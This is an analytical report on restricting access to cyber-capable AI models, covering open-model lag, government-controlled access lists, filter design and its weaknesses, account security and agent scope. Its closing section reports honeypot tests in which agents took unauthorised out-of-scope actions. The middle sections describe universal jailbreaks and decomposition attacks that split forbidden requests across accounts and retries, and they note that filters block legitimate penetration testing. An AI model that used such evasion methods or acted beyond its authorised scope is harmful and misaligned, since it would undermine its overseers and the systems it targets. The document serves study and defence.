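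Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, arrived at a similar figure using 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. It estimates that open models lag the best closed ones by 5.7 months, which is also how long it estimates the best models have recently taken to double the length of task they can handle. On those figures, open models can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones.

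The most recent estimate is from 16 October. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, placed GLM-5.3 on Epoch's index of cyber ability.

| Source | What it measured | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| Lyptus Research | Offensive cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
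| AISI | GLM-5.2 on short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 on a cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figure fell from the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025, while Epoch's figure for general ability rose from three months to four. The tests are too different to settle this, but they all support the critics' claim that the head start lasts only months.

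An average lag can also hide gaps in particular skills. In SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep said that GLM-5.2 had narrowly beaten Claude at detecting one common type of flaw. But he thought no open-weight model was close to Mythos at turning flaws into working exploits. A later joint test by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), supported his view. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models on exploits.

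Fasano and colleagues found GLM-5.3 strong at building complete exploits on its own, and they write that models with abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic restricted in April, "have now arrived". CAISI had published an assessment of GLM-5.3 by 17 September, a little over five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic had forecast that such models would arrive in 6 to 12 months, and the first came less than four months after the forecast. Lee and Barry's figure is less alarming. If they count back from GLM-5.3's release, their figure means that it matches the closed models of mid-March at the latest, several weeks before Mythos Preview appeared.

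### What a few months are worth

Supporters of access tiers usually reply that defenders can use those months to find and fix flaws. AISI calls this "preparation time", and the organisations with access seem to have used it, since Project Glasswing's partners patched thousands of flaws. But their patches don't show what happened to organisations outside the programme.

Security fixes can also help attackers before users install them. Firefox's developers publish the source code of security fixes before the updated browser reaches users, assuming that attackers can't turn a fix into an exploit in between. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that this assumption no longer holds. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. In at least one case, an attacker could take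 files from a user's computer just by getting the user to visit a malicious website.

The result weakens the reply about patching, because a programme that finds thousands of flaws also produces thousands of fixes, and attackers may now be able to use some of those fixes to find the flaws. Earlier open access would not necessarily have been safer, because attackers would have had the same tool while more of the flaws were still unfixed. The experiment shows that a head start is much more useful to software makers who can deliver updates quickly.

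Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, questions whether the head start was needed. In early autumn he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the same threshold, and that more than a month after its release there was little public sign of harm. Adrian Sanabria offers an explanation in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026). Opportunistic attackers still make money from flaws that are years old, and by mid-September he had seen no increase in their use of zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. If he is right, tiers that restrict the discovery of new flaws withhold a capability most criminals don't yet need.

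A surge of critical vulnerability disclosures, known as "Black October", then affected GitLab, among others. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it. He now thinks "fine" may be the wrong word for the coming, expensive change in how companies maintain software. He also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack, since the criminal in the Firefox example would still have to lure people to the website.

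The surge in disclosures doesn't settle the argument, because a disclosure can mean that a defender found the flaw first. The Next Web calls OpenAI's bet on a head start reasonable but unfalsifiable, arguing that nobody can prove the head start ended at the right moment. "Unfalsifiable" is a little too strong, because researchers could compare successful attacks on organisations that had early access with attacks on similar organisations that didn't, although the first group probably had better security to begin with.

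### Who decides who gets access

The third objection is that when a company restricts a model to a list of approved customers, somebody else can take control of that list. This would be a problem even if tiers worked perfectly. In 2026 the US government took control of such a list within months.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them. The order calls this a voluntary framework. R&D World reports that it applies to models above a level of cyber capability that the government measures with a classified benchmark. The order lets the administration define which models are covered.

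Later that month, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then took both offline within days. A government directive had barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic presumably couldn't separate them from other users quickly enough. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. There were about 20 such customers, and OpenAI named none of them (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Hours later, Anthropic said the government would let it restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer of the two, stayed offline for the time being.

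Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the administration was choosing company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, attacked the technical basis. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, and found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't also pose. Even OpenAI, which complied, said this kind of government process shouldn't become the long-term default.

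The government later lifted the directive but continued to help choose who gets early access. In August, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency had taken a key role in the voluntary testing programme, and that the agency's deputy director wouldn't say which companies were taking part. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described a "trusted partner" programme that gives member companies the most advanced models before the public gets them. Since October, Anthropic and the US government have together reviewed each application for Specialized Access, Anthropic's top tier.

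A government can reasonably claim a say over tools that can attack power grids, since it may know, for example, that an applicant is a front for a hostile state. But it can use the same power for other purposes. When Anthropic needed approval for Mythos 5, it was already suing the government over being designated a national security risk. The Pentagon had made that designation after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war. Nobody has shown that the dispute affected the decision on Mythos 5, but it can't be ruled out without published reasons.

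Foreign users have particular reason to worry. A hospital in Lisbon that relied on Fable 5 lost access in June because of a decision in Washington that it could not contest. Pedhapati and colleagues cite export controls as one reason for testing open-weight models. AISI is concerned about the cyber capabilities of open-weight models, but it sees a benefit in them, because no provider can change or withdraw a model that people already have. It adds that some safety research needs access to the weights.

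Access tiers also give companies power over their competitors. The Next Web reports that Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks can build OpenAI's restricted models into their own products. To get the same models, a start-up that competes with them may have to explain its business to OpenAI, which also sells security tools.

The government's controls also apply to the wrong models if the aim is to stop attackers. According to The Next Web, the White House framework so far doesn't cover open-weight models. As a result, the models released with the fewest safeguards get the least official scrutiny.

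### Wider access, published rules and appeals

Supporters of tiers reply that access can widen as defenders catch up, and it has. GPT-5.6 Sol had about 20 approved customers in June and became a standard model for Daybreak Blue in August. Anthropic has added partners to Project Glasswing and now takes applications from individuals. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak.

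But the top tier gets new capabilities too. By November, OpenAI was offering GPT-6 Cyber only to selected Daybreak Red customers, so a researcher on a lower tier may eventually get each new capability but always be a generation behind. Access can also shrink suddenly, as it did for users of Fable 5.

Published criteria offer some protection against arbitrary choices. If a firm met every condition in Anthropic's guide and was turned down, it could point to the mismatch, though it couldn't insist on approval. The government's approvals in June offered less protection, and a developer can't check its own model against a classified benchmark.

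So far, the case for appeals has little evidence behind it. Negotiation between companies and senior officials worked in June, but a penetration tester whose application fails doesn't have that option. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, two days before the company announced its limited release. O'Brien reports that Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress".

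## Can a filter tell which requests are dangerous?

Critics of access tiers complain that filters refuse honest defenders, while supporters worry that filters let criminals through. A provider can usually reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. The better a filter distinguishes defenders from criminals, the less the provider has to rely on vetting users.

### How a classifier applies written rules

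*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the design that Anthropic's current filters developed from. A developer starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but not helping to purify restricted chemicals. Without the list of permitted uses, the classifier refuses too many harmless requests.

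A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers for every category. The developer translates and rewords them, adds disguises that attackers have used before, mixes in harmless requests, and trains a classifier on the result. To cover a new threat, the developer edits the rules, generates new examples and retrains. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard avoids retraining by reading the written policy each time it classifies a text. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, this suits policies that change quickly and services that need accurate, explained decisions more than fast ones.

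Anthropic's 2025 system used two classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the answer. After each token the model produced, the second classifier estimated the chance that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer when the estimate passed a threshold. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also interrupts more legitimate users.

Some answers look harmless without the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) therefore replaced the separate prompt and answer classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads both together. It was harder to evade but needed 50 percent more computing, so they put a check that needed less computing in front of it.

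The check that needs less computation is a linear probe. As a model produces each token, it computes many internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, that takes about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion. The probe's training averages its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop a conversation.

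The probe screens all traffic. Its threshold can be low, because passing it leads only to a second check, in which a larger classifier reads the exchange and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the second check work better together than either does alone because they tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic for a month from 1 December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of the traffic and the whole system refused 0.05 percent, so the second check cleared about 99 of every 100 escalated exchanges.

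### What the testers found

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of their filter and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a subject. They chose this target because a novice building a weapon needs help with many steps and can't tell which answers are correct, so getting one answer past the filter is of little use.

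The testers worked for more than 3,000 hours on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No tester got all ten answered in at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives. The one apparent success came from a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged it.

That early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical for ordinary use. An improved version refused more than 95 percent of a set of automated test attacks, while the model alone refused 14 percent. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent. These figures are for a different system from the one that withstood the human testers, so the experiments don't show that a single filter both withstood those testers and added so little to refusals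 and running costs.

Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs in a similar way, using eight questions. They recorded a high-risk vulnerability whenever an attack got more than five questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the older filters | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
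| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large enough to change which filters a provider can run. If the older filters added the 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model that Sharma and colleagues measured, the newest would add less than 1 percent.

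The evidence on robustness is weaker because testers found only one vulnerability in the newest design. If that design were no more robust than the oldest, they would have found three to four on average in the same number of attempts, but would still have found one or none about 12 percent of the time. The protected models and some of the questions and rewards also differed between rounds. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the design with two classifiers in sequence, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

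Most published attacks that defeat filters work because the model can interpret something the filter can't. But even a successful attack can make the model's answers worse. Of the methods that Cunningham and colleagues examined, one cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74.2 percent to 49 percent, and another cut it to 32.3 percent. The difference between the two results worried them because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy even less.

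### Why cybersecurity is harder to filter

All these tests concerned weapons that few people ask about. The requests a cyber filter must judge look much more like ordinary programming. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for models like Mythos to be released to everyone.

A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, with the same weights as Mythos 5 and additional filters. Its *System Card* (2026) for the two models explains that the new classifiers react to topics, including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When the cyber classifier triggers, the older Opus 4.8 takes over, which inconveniences an honest user less than a refusal would. Anthropic concluded from its tests that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

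A filter that reacts to a whole topic can catch dangerous requests but also flag harmless ones. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi reports that safety classifiers triggered 42 percent of the time on the FrontierBench benchmark, falling to 5 percent with Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July. The classifiers on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never triggered on that benchmark.

Some of the improvement may come from a change in the rules. According to NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, Opus 5's filters let everyone search source code for flaws but block the same search in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software. Someone who has a program's source code often works on it, while anyone can get a compiled copy, so the form of the code is rough evidence of permission to look for flaws. This evidence is poor for open-source software, because anyone, including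 a criminal, can download the source code.

Anthropic became more cautious again with Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. The model's *System Card* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model has stronger cyber skills, so the filters will continue to block some harmless work. They make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's filters did at launch but trigger more readily than Opus 5's. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak, though Anderson's warning about failed break-in attempts applies to this search too.

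### Why most flags are false alarms

Even an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms when malicious requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 95 percent of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of honest ones. In 10,000 requests, it will flag about 50 honest ones and probably the malicious one.

The provider can raise the threshold, or it can vet users so that fewer of the requests are malicious. The table uses invented figures to show the effect of both changes on a million requests. In this example, the filter catches 80 percent of malicious requests and flags 0.05 percent of honest ones at the higher threshold, and vetting stops nine in ten criminals.

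| Users | Filter setting | Honest requests flagged | Malicious requests flagged | Malicious requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unvetted (1 in 10,000 malicious) | Strict | 5,000 | 95 | 5 |
| Unvetted (1 in 10,000 malicious) | Lenient | 500 | 80 | 20 |
| Vetted (1 in 100,000 malicious) | Strict | 5,000 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Vetted (1 in 100,000 malicious) | Lenient | 500 | 8 | 2 |

The lenient filter applied to vetted users misses fewer malicious requests than the strict filter applied to unvetted users, and it raises a tenth as many false alarms. Vetting also makes each flag less likely to be correct. With the strict filter, one flag in 54 is correct for unvetted users, but only about one in 530 is correct for vetted users.

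A provider can work out whether a flag justifies a refusal:

odds of malice after a flag = odds before × detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate

The strict filter's detection rate is 190 times its false-alarm rate, so a flag raises the odds for unvetted users from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 53. For vetted users, the odds after a flag are only about 1 in 526. In the earlier vetting example, the harm was 100 times the benefit and the limit was 1 in 100, so the provider should refuse flagged requests from unvetted users but answer those from vetted users. If the harm were 10,000 times the benefit, it should refuse flagged requests from both groups.

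This calculation assumes that the filter flags honest users equally often in both groups, which is unlikely. A penetration tester's ordinary work looks like an attack, and Anthropic's standard filters blocked every trial on CyScenarioBench. If a filter flagged half of honest testers' requests, a flag would raise the odds that a tester was malicious by less than a factor of two. Averages for real traffic hide similar differences between users. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than an ordinary classifier did, so a chemist would probably meet more refusals than the overall 0.05 percent suggests.

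Criminals can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting past the filter, a criminal would be slightly more likely than not to succeed at least once in 14 attempts. Blocking is therefore more effective when the provider also suspends accounts that are flagged many times. Honest testers would be suspended too, unless the provider knew enough about their work to exempt them.

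### What a weaker filter cannot catch

A better classifier would reduce these errors, but *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that no improvement can make this kind of filtering reliable for every possible model. The proof covers filters that run much faster than the model they protect, as filters normally must. If a filter needed as much computing as the model, the paper argues, the developer might as well use the filter as the model.

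Their main theorem also assumes that the filter judges prompts without access to the model's weights or internal workings, and that ordinary prompts are varied. Finally, it assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are problems that nobody can solve without a certain amount of computing. Cryptographers widely use assumptions of this kind, but nobody has proved them. Under these conditions, there are models for which no such filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from ordinary ones.

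Checking the answers doesn't remove the problem. Ball and colleagues show that a model can produce harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter uses more computation than the model. The result applies when harm is hard to judge, as in their example of a long business plan that quietly recommends cutting costs by excluding certain kinds of customer.

The theorems prove that such models exist, but they don't show that Claude or GPT is one of them. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have led to real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network in 2016. Their argument is a good reason not to promise that a filter will catch everything. A filter that stops most attackers is still worth running, though,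 and the argument gives no estimate of how much a particular filter will miss.

The theorem about prompts also doesn't cover probes that read the model's activations, because they have access to its internals. A probe uses computation the model has already done, so it can need little extra compute. Nobody has proved that probes are reliable either, but the theorem gives developers a reason to prefer them to filters that see only text.

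### Harm assembled from permissible answers

A filter that judged every answer correctly could still fail to prevent harm. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues point out in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that a person can ask for the parts of a harmful result in separate conversations and combine them elsewhere. If each part is acceptable by itself, the filter is correct to allow it. To stop the person, the provider would have to refuse the parts, which many honest users need.

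The argument depends on the person knowing which parts to request and how to combine them. A novice usually doesn't know this, and an expert who does may need little help. Glukhov and colleagues therefore wanted providers to assess the practical risk case by case. They concluded that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring, instead of expecting a better classifier to solve it.

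A second model can supply some of the missing knowledge. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, had a small language model break a forbidden question into innocent-looking ones, put these to a larger model behind a filter, and use the replies to answer the original. The forbidden questions were multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry that stand in for dangerous knowledge. They measured the information gained as

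leakage = confidence afterwards × log(confidence afterwards ÷ confidence before)

where confidence is the probability that the small model gives to the correct answer. A rise from 25 to 90 percent, for example, scores about 1.15 with natural logarithms.

They compared this approach with a common jailbreak that tries to get the forbidden answer directly. In biology, splitting the question yielded about twice as much information as the jailbreak with each of two small models (0.95 against 0.43, and 0.59 against 0.28). It also set off the filter, Llama Guard 3, less often. In chemistry the advantage was clear with only one of the two models. The scores come from choosing the right answer from a list, which is much easier than doing laboratory work, so they don't show how much practical help an attacker would get.

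Glukhov and colleagues also prove that any defence guaranteeing a limit on this leakage must make the model less useful, because honest users lose some of the same information. The size of the loss depends on how much harmful and legitimate uses overlap. They overlap a lot in cybersecurity, where the same function may belong in both a backup program and ransomware.

### Watching more than one request

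A provider could try to recover the missing context by looking at a user's requests together. In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), detectors that read one prompt at a time missed misuse that an attacker had split across prompts, while detectors that followed a user's stream of requests showed promise.

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) agree that a monitor can stop such an attack if it can group all the attack's requests. But an attacker can use accounts that the provider can't connect. Suppose the provider receives requests for three parts of a harmful program, each from a different account. The accounts may belong to three strangers or to one criminal. If the provider's records are identical in both cases, any rule it applies to those records must treat both cases the same way.

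Sun and colleagues work out how well an ideal monitor could do if it had unlimited computing power and knew exactly what each request provides. If the attacker gets only one attempt and follows a fixed plan, the result depends on whether honest users who make similar requests also use new accounts that look like the attacker's. If they use long-standing accounts instead, the provider can be suspicious of new accounts without blocking many honest users. Otherwise, it can block more attacks only by blocking more honest users.

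Retries let an attacker defeat the filter even in the favourable case. The attacker learns from each refusal what will pass, and the chance of success approaches certainty if the provider insists on few false alarms.

To test this, the team built 91 tasks that models refuse to do directly, split them into 365 smaller pieces of functionality, and collected 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces. A defence could block at most 1 percent of these honest requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated traffic. The second limit is generous, since Anthropic's 2026 weapons filter refused only 0.05 percent of real traffic. Yet all ten defences either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many honest requests. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, at least 99 percent of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all succeeded within two.

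Sun and colleagues included only tasks that a weaker model could split into acceptable parts, which favoured the attacker. Their results therefore don't show how many real harms can be split this way. In their main measure, they also counted an attack as successful if the attacker received an answer to every necessary request, even if the answers wouldn't have worked together.

The attacks depend on fresh identities being easy to get, and vetting makes them harder to get. Anthropic allows one application per organisation to its Cyber Verification Program. By default, it also requires customers to let it keep their data and have people review automated flags. A criminal who wanted three accounts in the Red Team tier would need three organisations that could each pass the review.

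But a criminal may not need the restricted tier. If every part is acceptable for the public, he can request the parts through ordinary accounts, or from several companies, each of which has only its own records. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing faces the same difficulty, because it can connect interactions only when there is some reason to group them. A provider could move some of the parts into a restricted tier, but then honest programmers would have to apply for help they now get freely.

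## Can access be tied to the right person and purpose?

When a filter can't distinguish a defender from a criminal, the provider has to rely on what it knows about the user. Granting access assumes four things: the applicant is who she claims to be, she keeps control of her account, somebody with authority over the target has agreed to the work, and the AI agent stays within that agreement. Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. The hospital's penetration tester could be genuine but have her account stolen, or she could use her own account to attack a company that never hired her. The agent could also attack something else even if she gave it the right list of servers.

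Such a failure is becoming more dangerous. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the research systems of a simulated company in every run they completed. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But judging by Anthropic's own benchmark, filters might also do little to stop a criminal who took over an account in its Red Team tier.

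### Proving who is asking

Checks on ID documents and company registrations prevent impersonation, and a live selfie makes it harder to use someone else's ID. Anthropic wants the name on each piece of evidence to match the applicant's, and it prefers public registries to LinkedIn profiles and screenshots, which are easy to fake. Organisations with their own email domain apply from an address on that domain, so a stranger can't easily apply in a hospital's name.

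None of this reveals what the applicant intends to do. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days, which gives an honest firm time to correct its paperwork but also helps a dishonest one learn what gets approved.

For the upper two tiers, Anthropic requires organisations to promise that they run background checks. Anthropic therefore vets the organisation and relies on it to vet its staff. An approved customer can add people without a new application, but only from the team it named when it applied and only up to the tier's limit.

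The limits of 75 and 25 users reduce the risk from insiders. If each user had a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing access in a given year, a team of 75 would have about a 7 percent chance of at least one case, and a team of 25 about 2.5 percent. Every administrator of the customer's account counts towards the limit, presumably because administrators can give themselves access. If a customer exceeds the limit, all its workspaces (separate areas of its account) lose access to the programme until the number falls. This gives customers a strong incentive to keep the list short, but it may tempt colleagues to share a login.

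OpenAI admits individuals even to Daybreak Red, its upper tier, and they may have no employer to check their background or manage their laptop. *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the company controls access to both tiers through identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations. For a tester working alone, identity verification and account security have to replace much of the vetting and device management that an employer would otherwise do.

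### Keeping the account in the same hands

Anthropic requires stronger account security in higher tiers, and on 15 December 2026 it will raise the standard for the lowest one.

| Requirement | Defense Access now | Defense Access from 15 December | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in with more than a password | Any method | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant |
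| Keys that programs use to connect | Replaced every seven days | No long-lived keys | Replaced every seven days | Replaced every seven days |
| Company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Single sign-on, malware protection on managed devices | No | No | No | Yes |

Many services ask for a password and then a short code. A fake sign-in page can capture both while the code is still valid. Phishing-resistant sign-in instead uses a passkey, a secret that the user's device stores and uses to sign a challenge from the website. The signature works only for the genuine site, so a fake page can't use it to sign in. If the secret is in dedicated hardware, malicious software can't simply copy it to another machine.

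Since 1 September, OpenAI has required individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, to use hardware-backed passkeys, according to Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*. Yubico sells such keys and so has an interest in the rule, but the technical argument for them is sound. OpenAI added further identity and account requirements for GPT-6 Cyber, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

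Programs usually connect with an API key, a long string that they send with every request. Anyone who copies the key has the customer's access until the key expires. If customers replace keys every seven days, a thief who copies one at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average. This is much safer than a key that works until somebody notices the theft. But a full week would still be long enough to run ten attacks of the length AISI measured, one after another, and a thief could run several at once.

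This is a good reason to abandon long-lived keys, as Anthropic will require for Defense Access. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity through the platform it runs on and receives a temporary credential. The rules for the upper tiers are slightly confusing, because applicants promise to replace their keys every seven days but must also turn off API keys altogether in the Claude Console, the website where customers manage their access.

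If a provider accepts requests only from network addresses that the customer has registered, a thief with a stolen credential also has to get into the customer's network. Anthropic requires outbound controls, which limit what the customer's own machines can connect to. These controls can stop malicious software from sending a credential out and keep an agent away from servers unrelated to its job.

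Even a perfect sign-in can't protect a session that is already open on an infected computer. An employer that manages the device can install security updates promptly and lock a lost laptop. Single sign-on, which gives employees one company login for many services, lets the employer cut off a departing employee's access without remembering every account.

Anthropic's software enforces some of these rules by keeping a Console workspace inactive until it meets the requirements. For others, such as background checks, the company relies mainly on the customer's word.

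### The report about Mythos Preview

Confirmed misuse of vetted access is hard to find. The best-documented report concerns Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic restricted in April 2026. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that members of a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Bloomberg's evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group still had access when the story appeared. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating, and said it had no indication that the activity extended beyond the contractor's systems.

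If the account is accurate, the mistake was to assume that access would stay with the person who received it. The identity check itself would not have failed, because the contractor's employee was a real person who had been given access. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* adds that the group reportedly did not exploit a traditional software flaw.

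Someone also seems to have assumed that outsiders couldn't reach a model if Anthropic hadn't published its location. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* criticises the reliance on vendor environments instead of technical controls. Anderson's reference monitor would have checked on every request whether that account was entitled to use that model, which hiding the model's address does not do.

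Phishing-resistant sign-in does little against someone who willingly shares access. Requiring managed devices and registered network addresses might have helped, because outsiders would have needed one of the contractor's machines or a way into its network. Monitoring for cyberattacks would probably have missed the group, which reportedly used the model for other things. A provider could still notice one account active from several places at once.

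### Whether the owner has agreed

A provider can't see a tester's contract when a request arrives, so it mostly relies on promises. Anthropic requires in-house and government red teams to confirm that each test is approved in advance. The evidence it lists for penetration testing firms includes no such confirmation, although these firms are paid to attack other people's systems.

To get a client service approved, a firm has to explain how the service runs, who operates the model and what clients receive, and name a company officer who signs off. The approval makes someone accountable, but it covers the service as a whole, not each client's permission. OpenAI's legal attestations similarly make a false claim easier to punish but don't prevent it.

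Providers could ask for technical proof that applicants control the systems they want tested. Before linking a cloud account to the programme, Anthropic has the applicant run a command to show that he administers it. Similarly, the hospital could run a command on each server it wants tested, and the enforcement module could then block an agent from connecting to anything else. This would catch mistyped addresses and false claims. However, the hospital might pass the check for a server that it administers but another company owns, and a criminal who had already taken over a server could pass too. The check also wouldn't prevent a tester from copying out an exploit and using it elsewhere.

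### Serving clients without passing on the tier

Independent bug hunting within the rules of a company's bug bounty program counts as internal use, which Anthropic's ordinary approvals cover. For client work, the rules depend largely on who writes the prompts.

| Arrangement | Who directs the model | What the client receives | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | The approved firm's staff | Finished work that the staff have reviewed | Accepts applications |
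| Constrained product | The firm's software, for a defensive purpose | Results, but not the model's raw output | Accepts applications for Defense Access, with data retention on |
| Another company's platform | A user who has applied to Anthropic | The model's answers | Available for Defense and Red Team Access |
| Unconstrained product | Potentially any client | The model's answers | Not yet available |

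An unconstrained product would give the tier's access to people Anthropic had not vetted. Suppose a testing firm with Red Team Access put a chat window on its website. A criminal who bought a subscription could ask for exploits, and every request would reach Anthropic under the firm's name. The firm could still pass every check on its identity, sign-in and devices. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

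The third row of the table shows that Anthropic doesn't object to prompts that arrive through another company's software. A platform's user can have access if Anthropic has vetted that user. An unconstrained product could work the same way if each client applied separately, but the firm would then have to turn away clients who need an answer the same day.

The managed service relies on the firm's staff to notice and refuse improper requests from clients. Withholding the model's raw output also matters, because the model may produce a working exploit while preparing a report that only needs to describe the flaw.

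OpenAI places fewer restrictions on partners that build its cyber models into their products, so how well its tiers work depends partly on what those partners' customers can ask the model to do.

Some of Anthropic's rules guard against accidents. A customer can't assign the programme to its default workspace, and it must keep internal security work separate from traffic that serves its own clients. Team plans can't separate users, so access applies to everybody on the account, and a firm needs approval to serve clients from it.

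Deliberate resale is harder to catch. Anthropic can remove a firm that serves clients without approval, but a prompt from a paying stranger looks much like one from an employee. Reviewers could check the data Anthropic keeps for signs of resale, such as unrelated targets or sudden changes in working hours, though a busy testing firm might show both.

### Whether the agent stays within its scope

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* treats malicious users and models that take unauthorised action themselves as separate dangers. Checks on people address only the first, because an agent can exceed its scope even when it works for an honest tester who has the hospital's permission.

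OpenAI tested GPT-6 Cyber with a honeypot, a decoy that tempts an agent to leave its authorised scope. OpenAI reported in November that the model took out-of-scope actions in 0.07 percent of runs, compared with 5.51 percent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The model took no such actions with the prompt OpenAI uses in deployment.

The rate fell by a factor of almost 80. But if 0.07 percent also held for real tasks with similar temptations, a customer who ran 1,000 of them would have about an even chance of at least one violation. The zero is stronger evidence if it comes from more runs, but even 1,000 runs without a violation would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 percent, so they wouldn't prove that the deployment prompt had made any difference.

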